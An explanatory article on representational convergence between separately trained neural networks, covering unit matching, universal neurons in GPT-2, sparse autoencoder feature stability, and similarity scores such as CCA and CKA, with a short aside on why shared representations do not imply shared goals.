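# Representational convergence between independently trained neural networks, and what it implies about their goals

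## Representations, and what it means for two networks to share one

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrive at similar internal descriptions of the same inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs do well on some numerical measure. That measure usually applies only to the outputs, so two training runs could in principle solve the same task with quite different internals, but the internals often look alike. Much of the difficulty is in defining what it means for two networks to have the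 same internals.

### A network with two hidden units

The exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives a network for it with two hidden units, the smallest number that will do:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU is a common rule for turning a unit's weighted sum into its activation: it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Call this the difference network. Another pair of units, which works with the sum of the inputs, solves the same task:

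h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

A network's representation of an input at the hidden layer is the pair of numbers (h₁, h₂) it computes for that input. In a large model, each layer has its own representation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Stacking a layer's representations of a set of inputs gives its activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit.

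| Input (x₁, x₂) | Difference network (h₁, h₂) | Sum network (h₁, h₂) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The last step, from h to y, is the readout. Here it is a linear weighted sum, with weights (1, 1) in the difference network and (1, −2) in the sum network. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. A single unit can encode a feature, as the first unit of the difference network does for "x₂ is larger than x₁", but some features are encoded only by several units together. For example, the difference network encodes "exactly one input is on" only in the sum h₁ + h₂. This sum, which the readout computes, measures position along a diagonal direction in the plane whose axes are the two units.

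In practice, nobody sets such weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, and a single number, the seed, determines those random choices. Rerunning the same program with a new seed is the cleanest way to test how much of a network's internal structure depends on them. For example, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained ten copies of a language model for each of three training objectives, varied only the seed for the initial weights within each set of ten, and compared all 45 pairs in each set layer by layer.

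Even on XOR, the solution a network learns can depend on its random starting weights. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and found six distinct solutions. These fall into two families, which compute different functions that agree on the four XOR inputs.

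### Why raw activations do not line up

Suppose one training run produces the difference network, and another produces the same network with its two hidden units swapped. Each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so both networks give the same output for every input. Yet the representation of (0, 1) is (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other. Someone who correlates unit 1 in the first network with unit 1 in the second over the four inputs gets −1/3, and would conclude that the networks have little in common.

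The order of the units in a layer carries no information, a property called permutation symmetry. A network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units has at least n₁! × n₂! × … equivalent orderings (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). A single layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸. Because the starting weights are random, training is no more likely to produce one of these orderings than another.

Relabelling would be a manageable nuisance if it were the only one, since one could search for the best matching of units. A linear readout brings in a much larger freedom. Write h for the representation as a column of numbers, W for the matrix of readout weights, and V for any invertible matrix. Replace h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹. The output becomes

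WV⁻¹ · Vh = Wh

which is what it was before. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, state the same fact for any layer that feeds into a fully connected one, meaning a layer whose units each take a weighted sum of all the activations before them. In the difference network, let V replace the two units with 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The input (0, 1) now has the representation (2, 1), and (1, 0) has (1, 1). The compensating readout has weights (0, 1). It gives the correct answer on all four inputs, with a first unit that no longer contributes anything.

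A hidden layer's activation function determines which maps V its incoming weights can absorb. If the layer is linear, they can absorb any V. If it uses ReLU, they cannot absorb every V. For example, h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, which no single ReLU unit computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the symmetries of common components. ReLU and tanh layers both allow permutations. ReLU layers also allow positive rescaling, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, while tanh layers also allow sign flips. The attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, has the full invertible-map symmetry. Attention multiplies two sets of learned vectors (queries and keys) together, so a map applied to the queries can cancel against one applied to the keys.

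So the symmetry of a linear readout allows more transformations than one ReLU layer can produce by reparameterisation alone. It still matters for comparing networks, because if one network's representation is h and another's is Vh, linear readouts can extract exactly the same information from both.

### Comparing inputs instead of units

Looking at which inputs the network places close together, instead of what each unit does, avoids the labelling problem. For a set of inputs with activation matrix H, the Gram matrix is HHᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j, calculated by multiplying the two lists of activations unit by unit and adding the results. The Gram matrix is also called a kernel or a representational similarity matrix.

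Each entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over units, so the order of the units does not affect it. Swapping the two units of the difference network leaves every entry unchanged, and so does any rotation or reflection of the representation. The matrix has one row and one column for each input, so a layer of 500 units and a layer of 4,000 give matrices of the same size for the same inputs.

Neuroscientists adopted this method early because their matching problem was harder. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that comparing activity patterns directly requires a correspondence between the neurons of two brains, or between neurons and the units of a model, and that establishing one generally takes a separate experiment. Tables of distances between stimuli can be compared without this correspondence, as long as both systems receive the same stimuli.

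The two XOR networks have different Gram matrices. The difference network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) perpendicular representations, with inner product 0, while the sum network gives them the same representation, with inner product 1, so later layers cannot distinguish the two inputs. No relabelling of units turns one arrangement into the other. Theiss and colleagues compared Gram matrices across their two families of XOR solutions and found them nearly uncorrelated.

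However, some harmless changes to a representation also change its Gram matrix. The matrix stays fixed under V only when V is a rotation or reflection (a permutation is a special case). The map used above changes the inner product between (0, 1) and (1, 0) from 0 to 3, although the outputs are the same and the same information is available to a linear readout. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the matrix. Which of these changes a comparison should ignore is a matter of choice, and the similarity scores in use ignore different ones.

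*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) attributes the number-by-number differences between runs with different seeds to the networks having learned the same intrinsic structure but expressing it in different coordinates. That may well be true of many pairs of large networks, but it isn't true in general, since the XOR runs above differ in structure as well as in coordinates.

### Four kinds of sameness

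"These two networks have converged" can mean that they have the same outputs, the same representation, the same training objective or the same goal. Arguments about convergence tend to shift between these meanings.

A claim that two networks have the same outputs must specify the inputs on which they return the same answers. The difference network and the sum network agree on all four XOR inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) the difference network returns 0 and the sum network returns 1. Equal accuracy is a weaker similarity, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different examples. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, trained on two blocks of digits in opposite orders, and then went through the same final phase of training.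 In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points, but they still disagreed on about 3% of test images. This is a small single-author study on an easy data set, but networks can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes on other data sets too.

Whether two networks share a representation also depends on which transformations are allowed. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) treat two activation matrices as equivalent when some transformation from an agreed group, such as permutations, rotations or all invertible linear maps, turns one into the other. Two networks can therefore share a representation if any invertible linear map is allowed but not if only permutations are.

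Neither of these two kinds of sameness implies the other. Changing the difference network's readout weights from (1, 1) to (1, −1), with the hidden layer unchanged, makes the output x₂ − x₁, a different function computed from an identical representation. Conversely, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network and found that the task barely constrains the hidden layer. They illustrate this with a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of those items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. Theiss and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

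Both papers establish what is possible, but not how far apart ordinary training runs end up. The evidence on that is mixed, even within single experiments. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly trained a classifier on small photographs, with a final representation of only two numbers. Some of the resulting models performed about equally well but had highly dissimilar representations. Yet certain classes, such as trucks and automobiles, ended up as neighbours in run after run.

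The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises, which developers write down as a formula. Runs that differ only in their random seed have the same objective, so the objective alone cannot explain any difference between them.

Here, a trained system's goal is what its choices in fact promote, which may differ from the formula used in training. The term is useful only for systems that select actions, so it doesn't usefully apply to an XOR network. If two such systems made the same choice in every possible situation, they would have the same goal under this definition. Agreement on a finite test doesn't guarantee that they have the same goal, because the objective constrains their behavior only on the training inputs and they may behave differently elsewhere, as the example of (0.5, 0.5) showed.

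Two taxi drivers who studied for the same licence exam can carry the same accurate map of the city in their heads and still have different goals. The exam rewards knowing the shortest route between any two addresses. One driver takes passengers by that route, while the other takes visitors the long way round to run up the fare. The dishonest driver needs the accurate map just as much as the honest one does, perhaps more. The two share a training objective and a representation, but their goals and outputs differ. An examiner who only repeated the licence questions would never discover the difference.

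### Why it matters whether networks share representations

If separate training runs reliably produce the same internal representations, then training has fewer possible solutions than the number of adjustable weights suggests, and what researchers learn by analyzing one model's internals is more likely to hold for the next. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect convergence to increase as models grow more general. They argue that each additional task adds a constraint, and that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.

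Theiss and colleagues object that the argument accounts for constraints but not capacity. Larger networks can implement any given function in more ways, so the set of workable implementations need not shrink when models grow along with their tasks. Something else, such as a bias in training toward simpler solutions, would have to narrow the set.

A system's goals depend on what it does with its features as well as on which features it has. Some people infer that if training narrows the representations a network can end up with, it also narrows the goals, but this inference needs an additional premise about readouts.

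## Matching the units of separately trained networks

The most literal way to test whether two networks share features is to take a unit in one and search the other for a unit that responds to the same inputs. Because of permutation symmetry, matching units sit at unrelated positions, so the search has to cover the whole layer. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made a first attempt at this in *Convergent Learning* and gave the question its name. They say networks show convergent learning when their features match individually, or when groups of features span similar low-dimensional spaces.

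### Pairing units by correlation

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each followed the design of AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. The original AlexNet left out some connections between layers so that it could run on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues restored them so that any grouping of units would come from training rather than the design. The four networks differed only in their random starting weights. Their top-1 accuracies (the share of validation images whose highest-ranked label is correct) ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

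A convolutional unit applies one small filter at every position in an image. For each unit, the researchers recorded its activations at every position in every validation image, then correlated them with the activations of every unit in the same layer of another network. For conv1, which has 96 units, this gives a 96-by-96 table of correlations. Correlation ignores the scale of a unit's activations, which is arbitrary because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units.

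One way to pair units from such a table is to match each unit in the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, even if several units end up sharing a partner. The other is to give every unit its own partner and choose the assignment with the highest total correlation. On conv1 the two methods agree for most units. When units can share a partner, the correlations fall from nearly 1 for the best pair to about 0.3 for the worst. The best pairs respond to almost identical image patches, while the least correlated units have no single counterpart in the other network.

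When the methods disagree, the one-to-one partner is often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

They also repeated the pairing with mutual information, which detects nonlinear dependence that correlation can miss. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same, so the choice of correlation probably doesn't explain the poor matches.

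### From single units to groups

Two networks can hold the same information even when the correlations between their units are low. In the XOR example, one version of the difference network has units 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂ in place of h₁ and h₂. The best one-to-one pairing of the old units with the new ones gives correlations of only 0.87 and 0.58, although each old unit is exactly a weighted sum of the new ones.

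Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each unit in one network from the units in the same layer of another. A penalty on the sizes of the weights pushed most of them to zero. If a single unit were enough to predict each unit in the other network, the networks would share a local code, with one feature per unit. If each prediction needed nearly all the units, the code would be fully distributed.

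The first two layers fell in between. On conv1, an average of 4.7 units predicted each target with an error of 0.235, against 0.170 with no penalty. On conv2, an average of 2.5 units gave an error of 0.392, against 0.372. The heaviest penalty raised the error to roughly 0.5 on every layer, which is about the error to expect from a useless map.

| Layer | Units | Units with no partner correlated above 0.5 | Lowest error of any linear map |
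|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.34 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.38 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.42 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.44 |

The maps predicted poorly from conv3 onward, even with no penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers really differ between networks or whether the maps had failed to train.

The last method looks for groups of units that span both networks. It treats all the units of a layer in the two networks as nodes in a graph, linked by their correlations, and uses spectral clustering to divide the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. One group contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects.

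Li and colleagues conclude that units span low-dimensional subspaces that are common to several networks, but that the particular directions individual units represent (the basis vectors) are not. Their evidence is good for the first two layers but limited for the rest.

### When subspaces fail to match

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaced these separate techniques with a single definition. A unit's activations over d inputs form a vector with d entries. A group of units spans a subspace, which consists of every weighted sum of their vectors. Two groups that span the same subspace can pass the same information to the next layer.

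Take a group X of units from one network and a group Y from the other. They form a match with tolerance ε if

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every unit x in X, and

dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every unit y in Y.

In a match, each group of units can reconstruct every unit in the other with a relative error of at most ε. Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, called the maximum match. The procedure for finding it starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly discards any that the other layer's remaining units cannot reconstruct within this error, until there are none left to discard. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

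A simple match is one that cannot be split into smaller matches. Swapping the two units of the difference network produces two simple matches, each between one unit and one original unit. Replacing them with 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂ produces one simple match, between both new units and both original units. The maximum match covers all the units in both cases, but only the swapped network shares individual features with the original.

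Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet image classifiers, which are deeper than AlexNet. Each experiment used five differently initialised networks. In most convolutional layers, the maximum match was close to empty. Layers near the input and output often scored higher, which the researchers attribute to the networks sharing the same input images and output labels. Even in these layers, they found very few small simple matches.

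Li and colleagues report shared subspaces and Wang and colleagues report almost none, but both can be right because Wang and colleagues use a much stricter test. Once the means are subtracted, a prediction that correlates with its target at r has a relative error of √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5, the cut-off in the table above, leaves an error of 0.87. Meeting an error tolerance of 0.3 requires a correlation of about 0.95.

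Repeatedly discarding the units that fail makes the test stricter still. For example, the hidden layers of the difference network and the sum network share a direction, because a weighted sum of the units in each gives the same output on all four inputs. At a tolerance of 0.75, both units of the difference network pass at first, with an error of 0.71, but both units of the sum network fail, with errors of 0.82 and 1. Discarding the sum network's units leaves nothing from which to reconstruct the difference network's units, so the score is zero. The score can therefore miss a shared direction if no unit lies close enough to it.

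The two studies' results on depth are also consistent. Li and colleagues found the best matches in the first layer and almost none in conv4, and VGG and ResNet have many more middle layers than AlexNet.

In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) interpret both earlier papers as showing that networks with different seeds have largely non-equivalent representations. Yet the linear maps they fitted between the last hidden layers of such networks explained much of the variance. The average was between 63% and 88% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, depending on the architecture, and between 54% and 66% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Even 88% leaves a relative error of about 0.35, so a typical unit would still fail at a tolerance of 0.3.

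Wang and colleagues asked whether their result meant that the networks had learned different representations or that subspace match was the wrong measure. Much of the disagreement comes from applying a pass-or-fail threshold to representations that partly overlap. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead measure the degree of similarity.

### Universal neurons in language models

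Papers on language models usually call the units in a feed-forward layer neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

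With tens of thousands of candidates, some high correlations will occur by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which is approximately a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best correlation with real neurons minus its average best correlation with the mixtures. This difference separates the contribution of individual neurons from that of the whole layer's geometry.

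Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal when its excess correlation was above 0.5. By this criterion, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, or 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. They say that no threshold is principled, so these percentages depend on a convention. The ranking of neurons is more informative. A neuron with a close partner in one copy usually had close partners in all of them, and the universal neurons tended to have clear meanings. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it.

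*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. Although these neurons are rare, disabling them significantly increased the models' prediction error.

The share was lower in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether larger models share fewer neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this across model families in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted "Rosetta Neurons", a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which had matched the units of an image generator with those of several other vision models. In the 2026 version, two neurons from different models match if each is the neuron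 in its own model that correlates most with the other. This rule needs no correlation threshold, so a pair can match with only a modest correlation.

The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend.

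Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of limited capacity. A network has N neurons and more features than neurons. The feature ranked r in importance is worth r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature from the others mixed in with it. The network then solves

maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little benefit. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the s_r shows that the budget κN grows in proportion to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If features need a certain cleanliness to produce matching neurons, the number of matches grows at the same rate. The observed exponents then correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

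Since β is fitted to the data, getting the right exponent is only weak support for the model. But the model also predicts that matched neurons become cleaner as networks grow, while the others remain mixtures, and the measurements agree. In one demonstration, a single matched neuron from a network with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98.

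The falling share of matched neurons does not necessarily conflict with the expectation of Huh and colleagues that larger models converge more, because two networks can mix the same features into their unmatched neurons in different proportions. Counting matched neurons cannot show whether the networks share features in this way.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions in the activation space of one layer. It approximates each activation vector h as

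h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary directions, and only a few of the coefficients z are above zero for any one input. Each direction counts as a feature, and its coefficient measures how strongly the feature is present.

The autoencoder's random starting weights add a second source of variation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated it by training autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features one to one and called a pair shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the dictionary directions and the weights that detect the features. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with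 about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other run.

Some of these unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

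Some earlier work had found more consistency between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that such work used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function, both of which increase the overlap in their own tests. Longer training also increases it.

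Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this dependence more finely by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depend heavily on how the autoencoder keeps its coefficients sparse:

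| Autoencoder type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest coefficients) | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type in the table also reconstructs the activations least accurately. More training doesn't remove the instability. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

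The 75% from Gerasimov and colleagues and the 42% from Paulo and Belrose are not directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose also required the detecting weights to agree and used a larger dictionary on a different model. The pairing method matters little, since both teams tried one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours and got almost the same matches with either method.

The threshold cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two directions at that angle are much closer than random directions typically are in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but they are far from identical. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every type of autoencoder, although the ranking of the types stayed the same.

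The unstable features rarely reappear individually from one run to another, but as a group they span nearly the same subspace in each run. In a synthetic test with known features, the autoencoders recovered ordinary features almost perfectly. When several features lay in the same plane, the autoencoders found the plane but chose different directions within it from run to run. Li and colleagues described the same pattern in the early layers of image classifiers, but here the underlying network is the same in every run, so the autoencoder method alone can produce the pattern.

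Comparisons between different language models must account for this. Junxuan Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Universality* (2025), identified corresponding autoencoder features across model architectures. A match rate of 40% between two models would look low by itself, but Paulo and Belrose found about the same rate between two autoencoders trained on a single model. Sharing a seed can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains why another team succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers.

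## Similarity scores: canonical correlation, kernel alignment, Procrustes and nearest neighbours

Similarity scores compare two whole activation matrices and return a single number. Most run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two representations are the same except for changes that the score ignores. The scores differ mainly in which changes they ignore.

A small example makes the differences visible. Take four inputs and a layer of two units with the activation matrix X, whose rows are

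(2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1).

The first unit separates the first two inputs from the last two, and the second unit separates the odd-numbered inputs from the even-numbered ones. Multiplying the second column of X by 10 gives Z, with rows (2, 10), (2, −10), (−2, 10), (−2, −10). Rotating X by 45 degrees gives R, with rows (1, 3), (3, 1), (−3, −1), (−1, −3), all divided by √2.

A linear readout can extract the same information from all three, because its weights can shrink the second unit or undo the rotation. But the inputs, plotted as points, form a rectangle with sides 4 and 2 in X and R, and one with sides 4 and 20 in Z. Most of the scores assume that every column averages zero, as it does here, so the usual first step is to subtract each unit's mean.

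### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The search then repeats among sums that are uncorrelated with the ones already found, until the smaller layer has no directions left. For activation matrices X and Y,

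ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ), with Xwᵢ and Yvᵢ uncorrelated with the earlier sums.

The usual score is the average of the ρᵢ. Some researchers average their squares instead.

One matrix calculation does the whole search:

1. Subtract each unit's mean.
2. Compute Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and Q_Y in the same way. This step, called whitening, gives every direction in a layer the same variance.
3. Find the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. These are the canonical correlations. (A matrix turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.)

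Whitening removes the factor of 10 from Z, so X and Z have the same Q and both canonical correlations are 1. They are also 1 for X and R. In general, the score stays the same if you apply an invertible linear map to either layer or add a constant to a unit. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues chose CCA for deep networks in *SVCCA* (2017) because this property let them compare layers whose units have no natural correspondence.

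The drawback is that whitening gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the most active one. Raghu and colleagues argue that many low-variance directions are noise. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and found that projecting one 512-unit layer onto its 25 best-matched directions left the network nearly as accurate as before. Their variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore keeps only enough of each layer's highest-variance directions to account for 99% of the variance, then averages the canonical correlations between the reduced layers.

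The score can depend heavily on the cut-off. The first unit has 80% of the variance in X, and the second has 96% of the variance in Z. A 99% threshold therefore keeps both units in each, and SVCCA gives 1. A 75% threshold keeps only the first unit of X and the second unit of Z, which are uncorrelated, so the score drops to 0. Rotations and uniform scaling still don't affect SVCCA, but other linear maps leave it unchanged only if they don't alter which directions are kept.

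A gentler remedy is to weight the correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and its final state were still changing after the network's accuracy had settled. They took the unsettled directions to be noise, which would make a plain average too low. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

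Σ αᵢρᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here xⱼ is the list of unit j's activations, and hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in the same layer, scaled to length 1. A direction gets a large weight if the layer's units have large components along it.

The weights come from only one of the two layers, so the score depends on which layer supplies them. Suppose the third and fourth rows of Z are swapped, giving (2, 10), (2, −10), (−2, −10), (−2, 10). Its first unit still matches the first unit of X, but its second unit is now uncorrelated with both units of X. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. PWCCA gives 0.67 with weights from X and 0.17 with weights from the altered Z, because the unmatched unit in Z has the larger activations. Rotating the layer that supplies the weights can also change the score, because the formula sums absolute values over units.

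### Why full linear invariance fails in wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map is useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows (inputs) and p ≥ n columns (units), each with linearly independent rows. If a score s does not change when any invertible linear map is applied to its first argument, then s(X, W) = s(Y, W) for every other representation W.

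The proof constructs a map that turns X into Y. Add p − n further rows to X, perpendicular to the existing ones, to make a square invertible matrix X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. It follows that

s(X, W) = s(XA, W) = s(Y, W).

Intuitively, a layer with as many units as inputs can produce any pattern of values over those inputs as a weighted sum of its units. All such layers span the same space, so a score that depends only on the space cannot distinguish them, whatever they have learned.

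For CCA, the problem appears with one fewer unit, because subtracting the means removes one dimension. If X gains a third unit with activations 1, −1, −1, 1, its three units span every mean-zero pattern over four inputs. All three canonical correlations between X and another three-unit layer filled with random numbers will then almost certainly be 1.

More inputs would solve this, but some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance itself. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns, even though a later layer could in principle compensate. They also observed that networks with different seeds develop similar high-variance directions, a similarity that CCA discards.

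They recommend disregarding only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Rotating a layer's activations does not change the range of likely training outcomes if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as in the standard Gaussian case. The resulting score still counts separate rescaling of ReLU units as a difference, even though the next layer's weights can compensate for it. A score that also disregarded this rescaling would have to disregard all invertible linear maps, and the theorem would apply again, because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

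### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares Gram matrices, the tables of inner products between inputs. The calculation for its linear form has three steps:

1. Subtract each unit's mean and form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
2. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products.
3. Divide by the square root of the same sum for K with itself times the same sum for L with itself.

The result equals

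CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two versions agree because adding up products of inner products between inputs gives the same total as adding up squared inner products between units.

In X, the first input has inner products 5, 3, −3 and −5 with the four inputs. In Z, they are 104, −96, 96 and −104. The first input therefore resembles the second in X but the third in Z. The other rows contain the same numbers in different orders, and the score for X and Z is 1856 / √(272 × 160,256), or about 0.28. Rotation does not change any inner product, so X and R score 1.

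Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA amounts to a weighted form of CCA. Let the u's be the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary over the inputs, and let the λ's be the variances along them, up to a constant factor. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢˣ λⱼʸ ⟨uᵢˣ, uⱼʸ⟩² / (√Σᵢ(λᵢˣ)² √Σⱼ(λⱼʸ)²).

Removing the λ's from the numerator of CKA and dividing by the number of units in the smaller layer instead gives the average squared canonical correlation. CKA thus weights agreement between directions in proportion to how much variance both layers have along them.

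Other kernels can replace the inner product. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' representations. A small bandwidth σ makes the score depend mostly on close pairs. The general formula is

tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and H is the matrix that subtracts means. Setting σ to a fixed fraction of the median distance keeps the score unchanged under uniform scaling. With 0.4 of the median, X and Z score about 0.43.

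### Finding the corresponding layer

If two networks have the same architecture and different seeds, the fourth layer of one should resemble the fourth layer of the other more than it resembles the second or the seventh. Kornblith and colleagues used this expectation to test similarity scores. For each layer in one network, they found the highest-scoring layer in the other and counted how often it was the corresponding layer.

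They ran the test on ten convolutional networks with ten layers each, trained on CIFAR-10, and left out the output layer. Random guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformer translation models, with 12 sublayers each, reading the activations at four points within each sublayer. The linear regression score is the share of one layer's variance that the best linear map from the other layer can predict.

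| Score | Correct, convolutional networks | Correct, Transformers (range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
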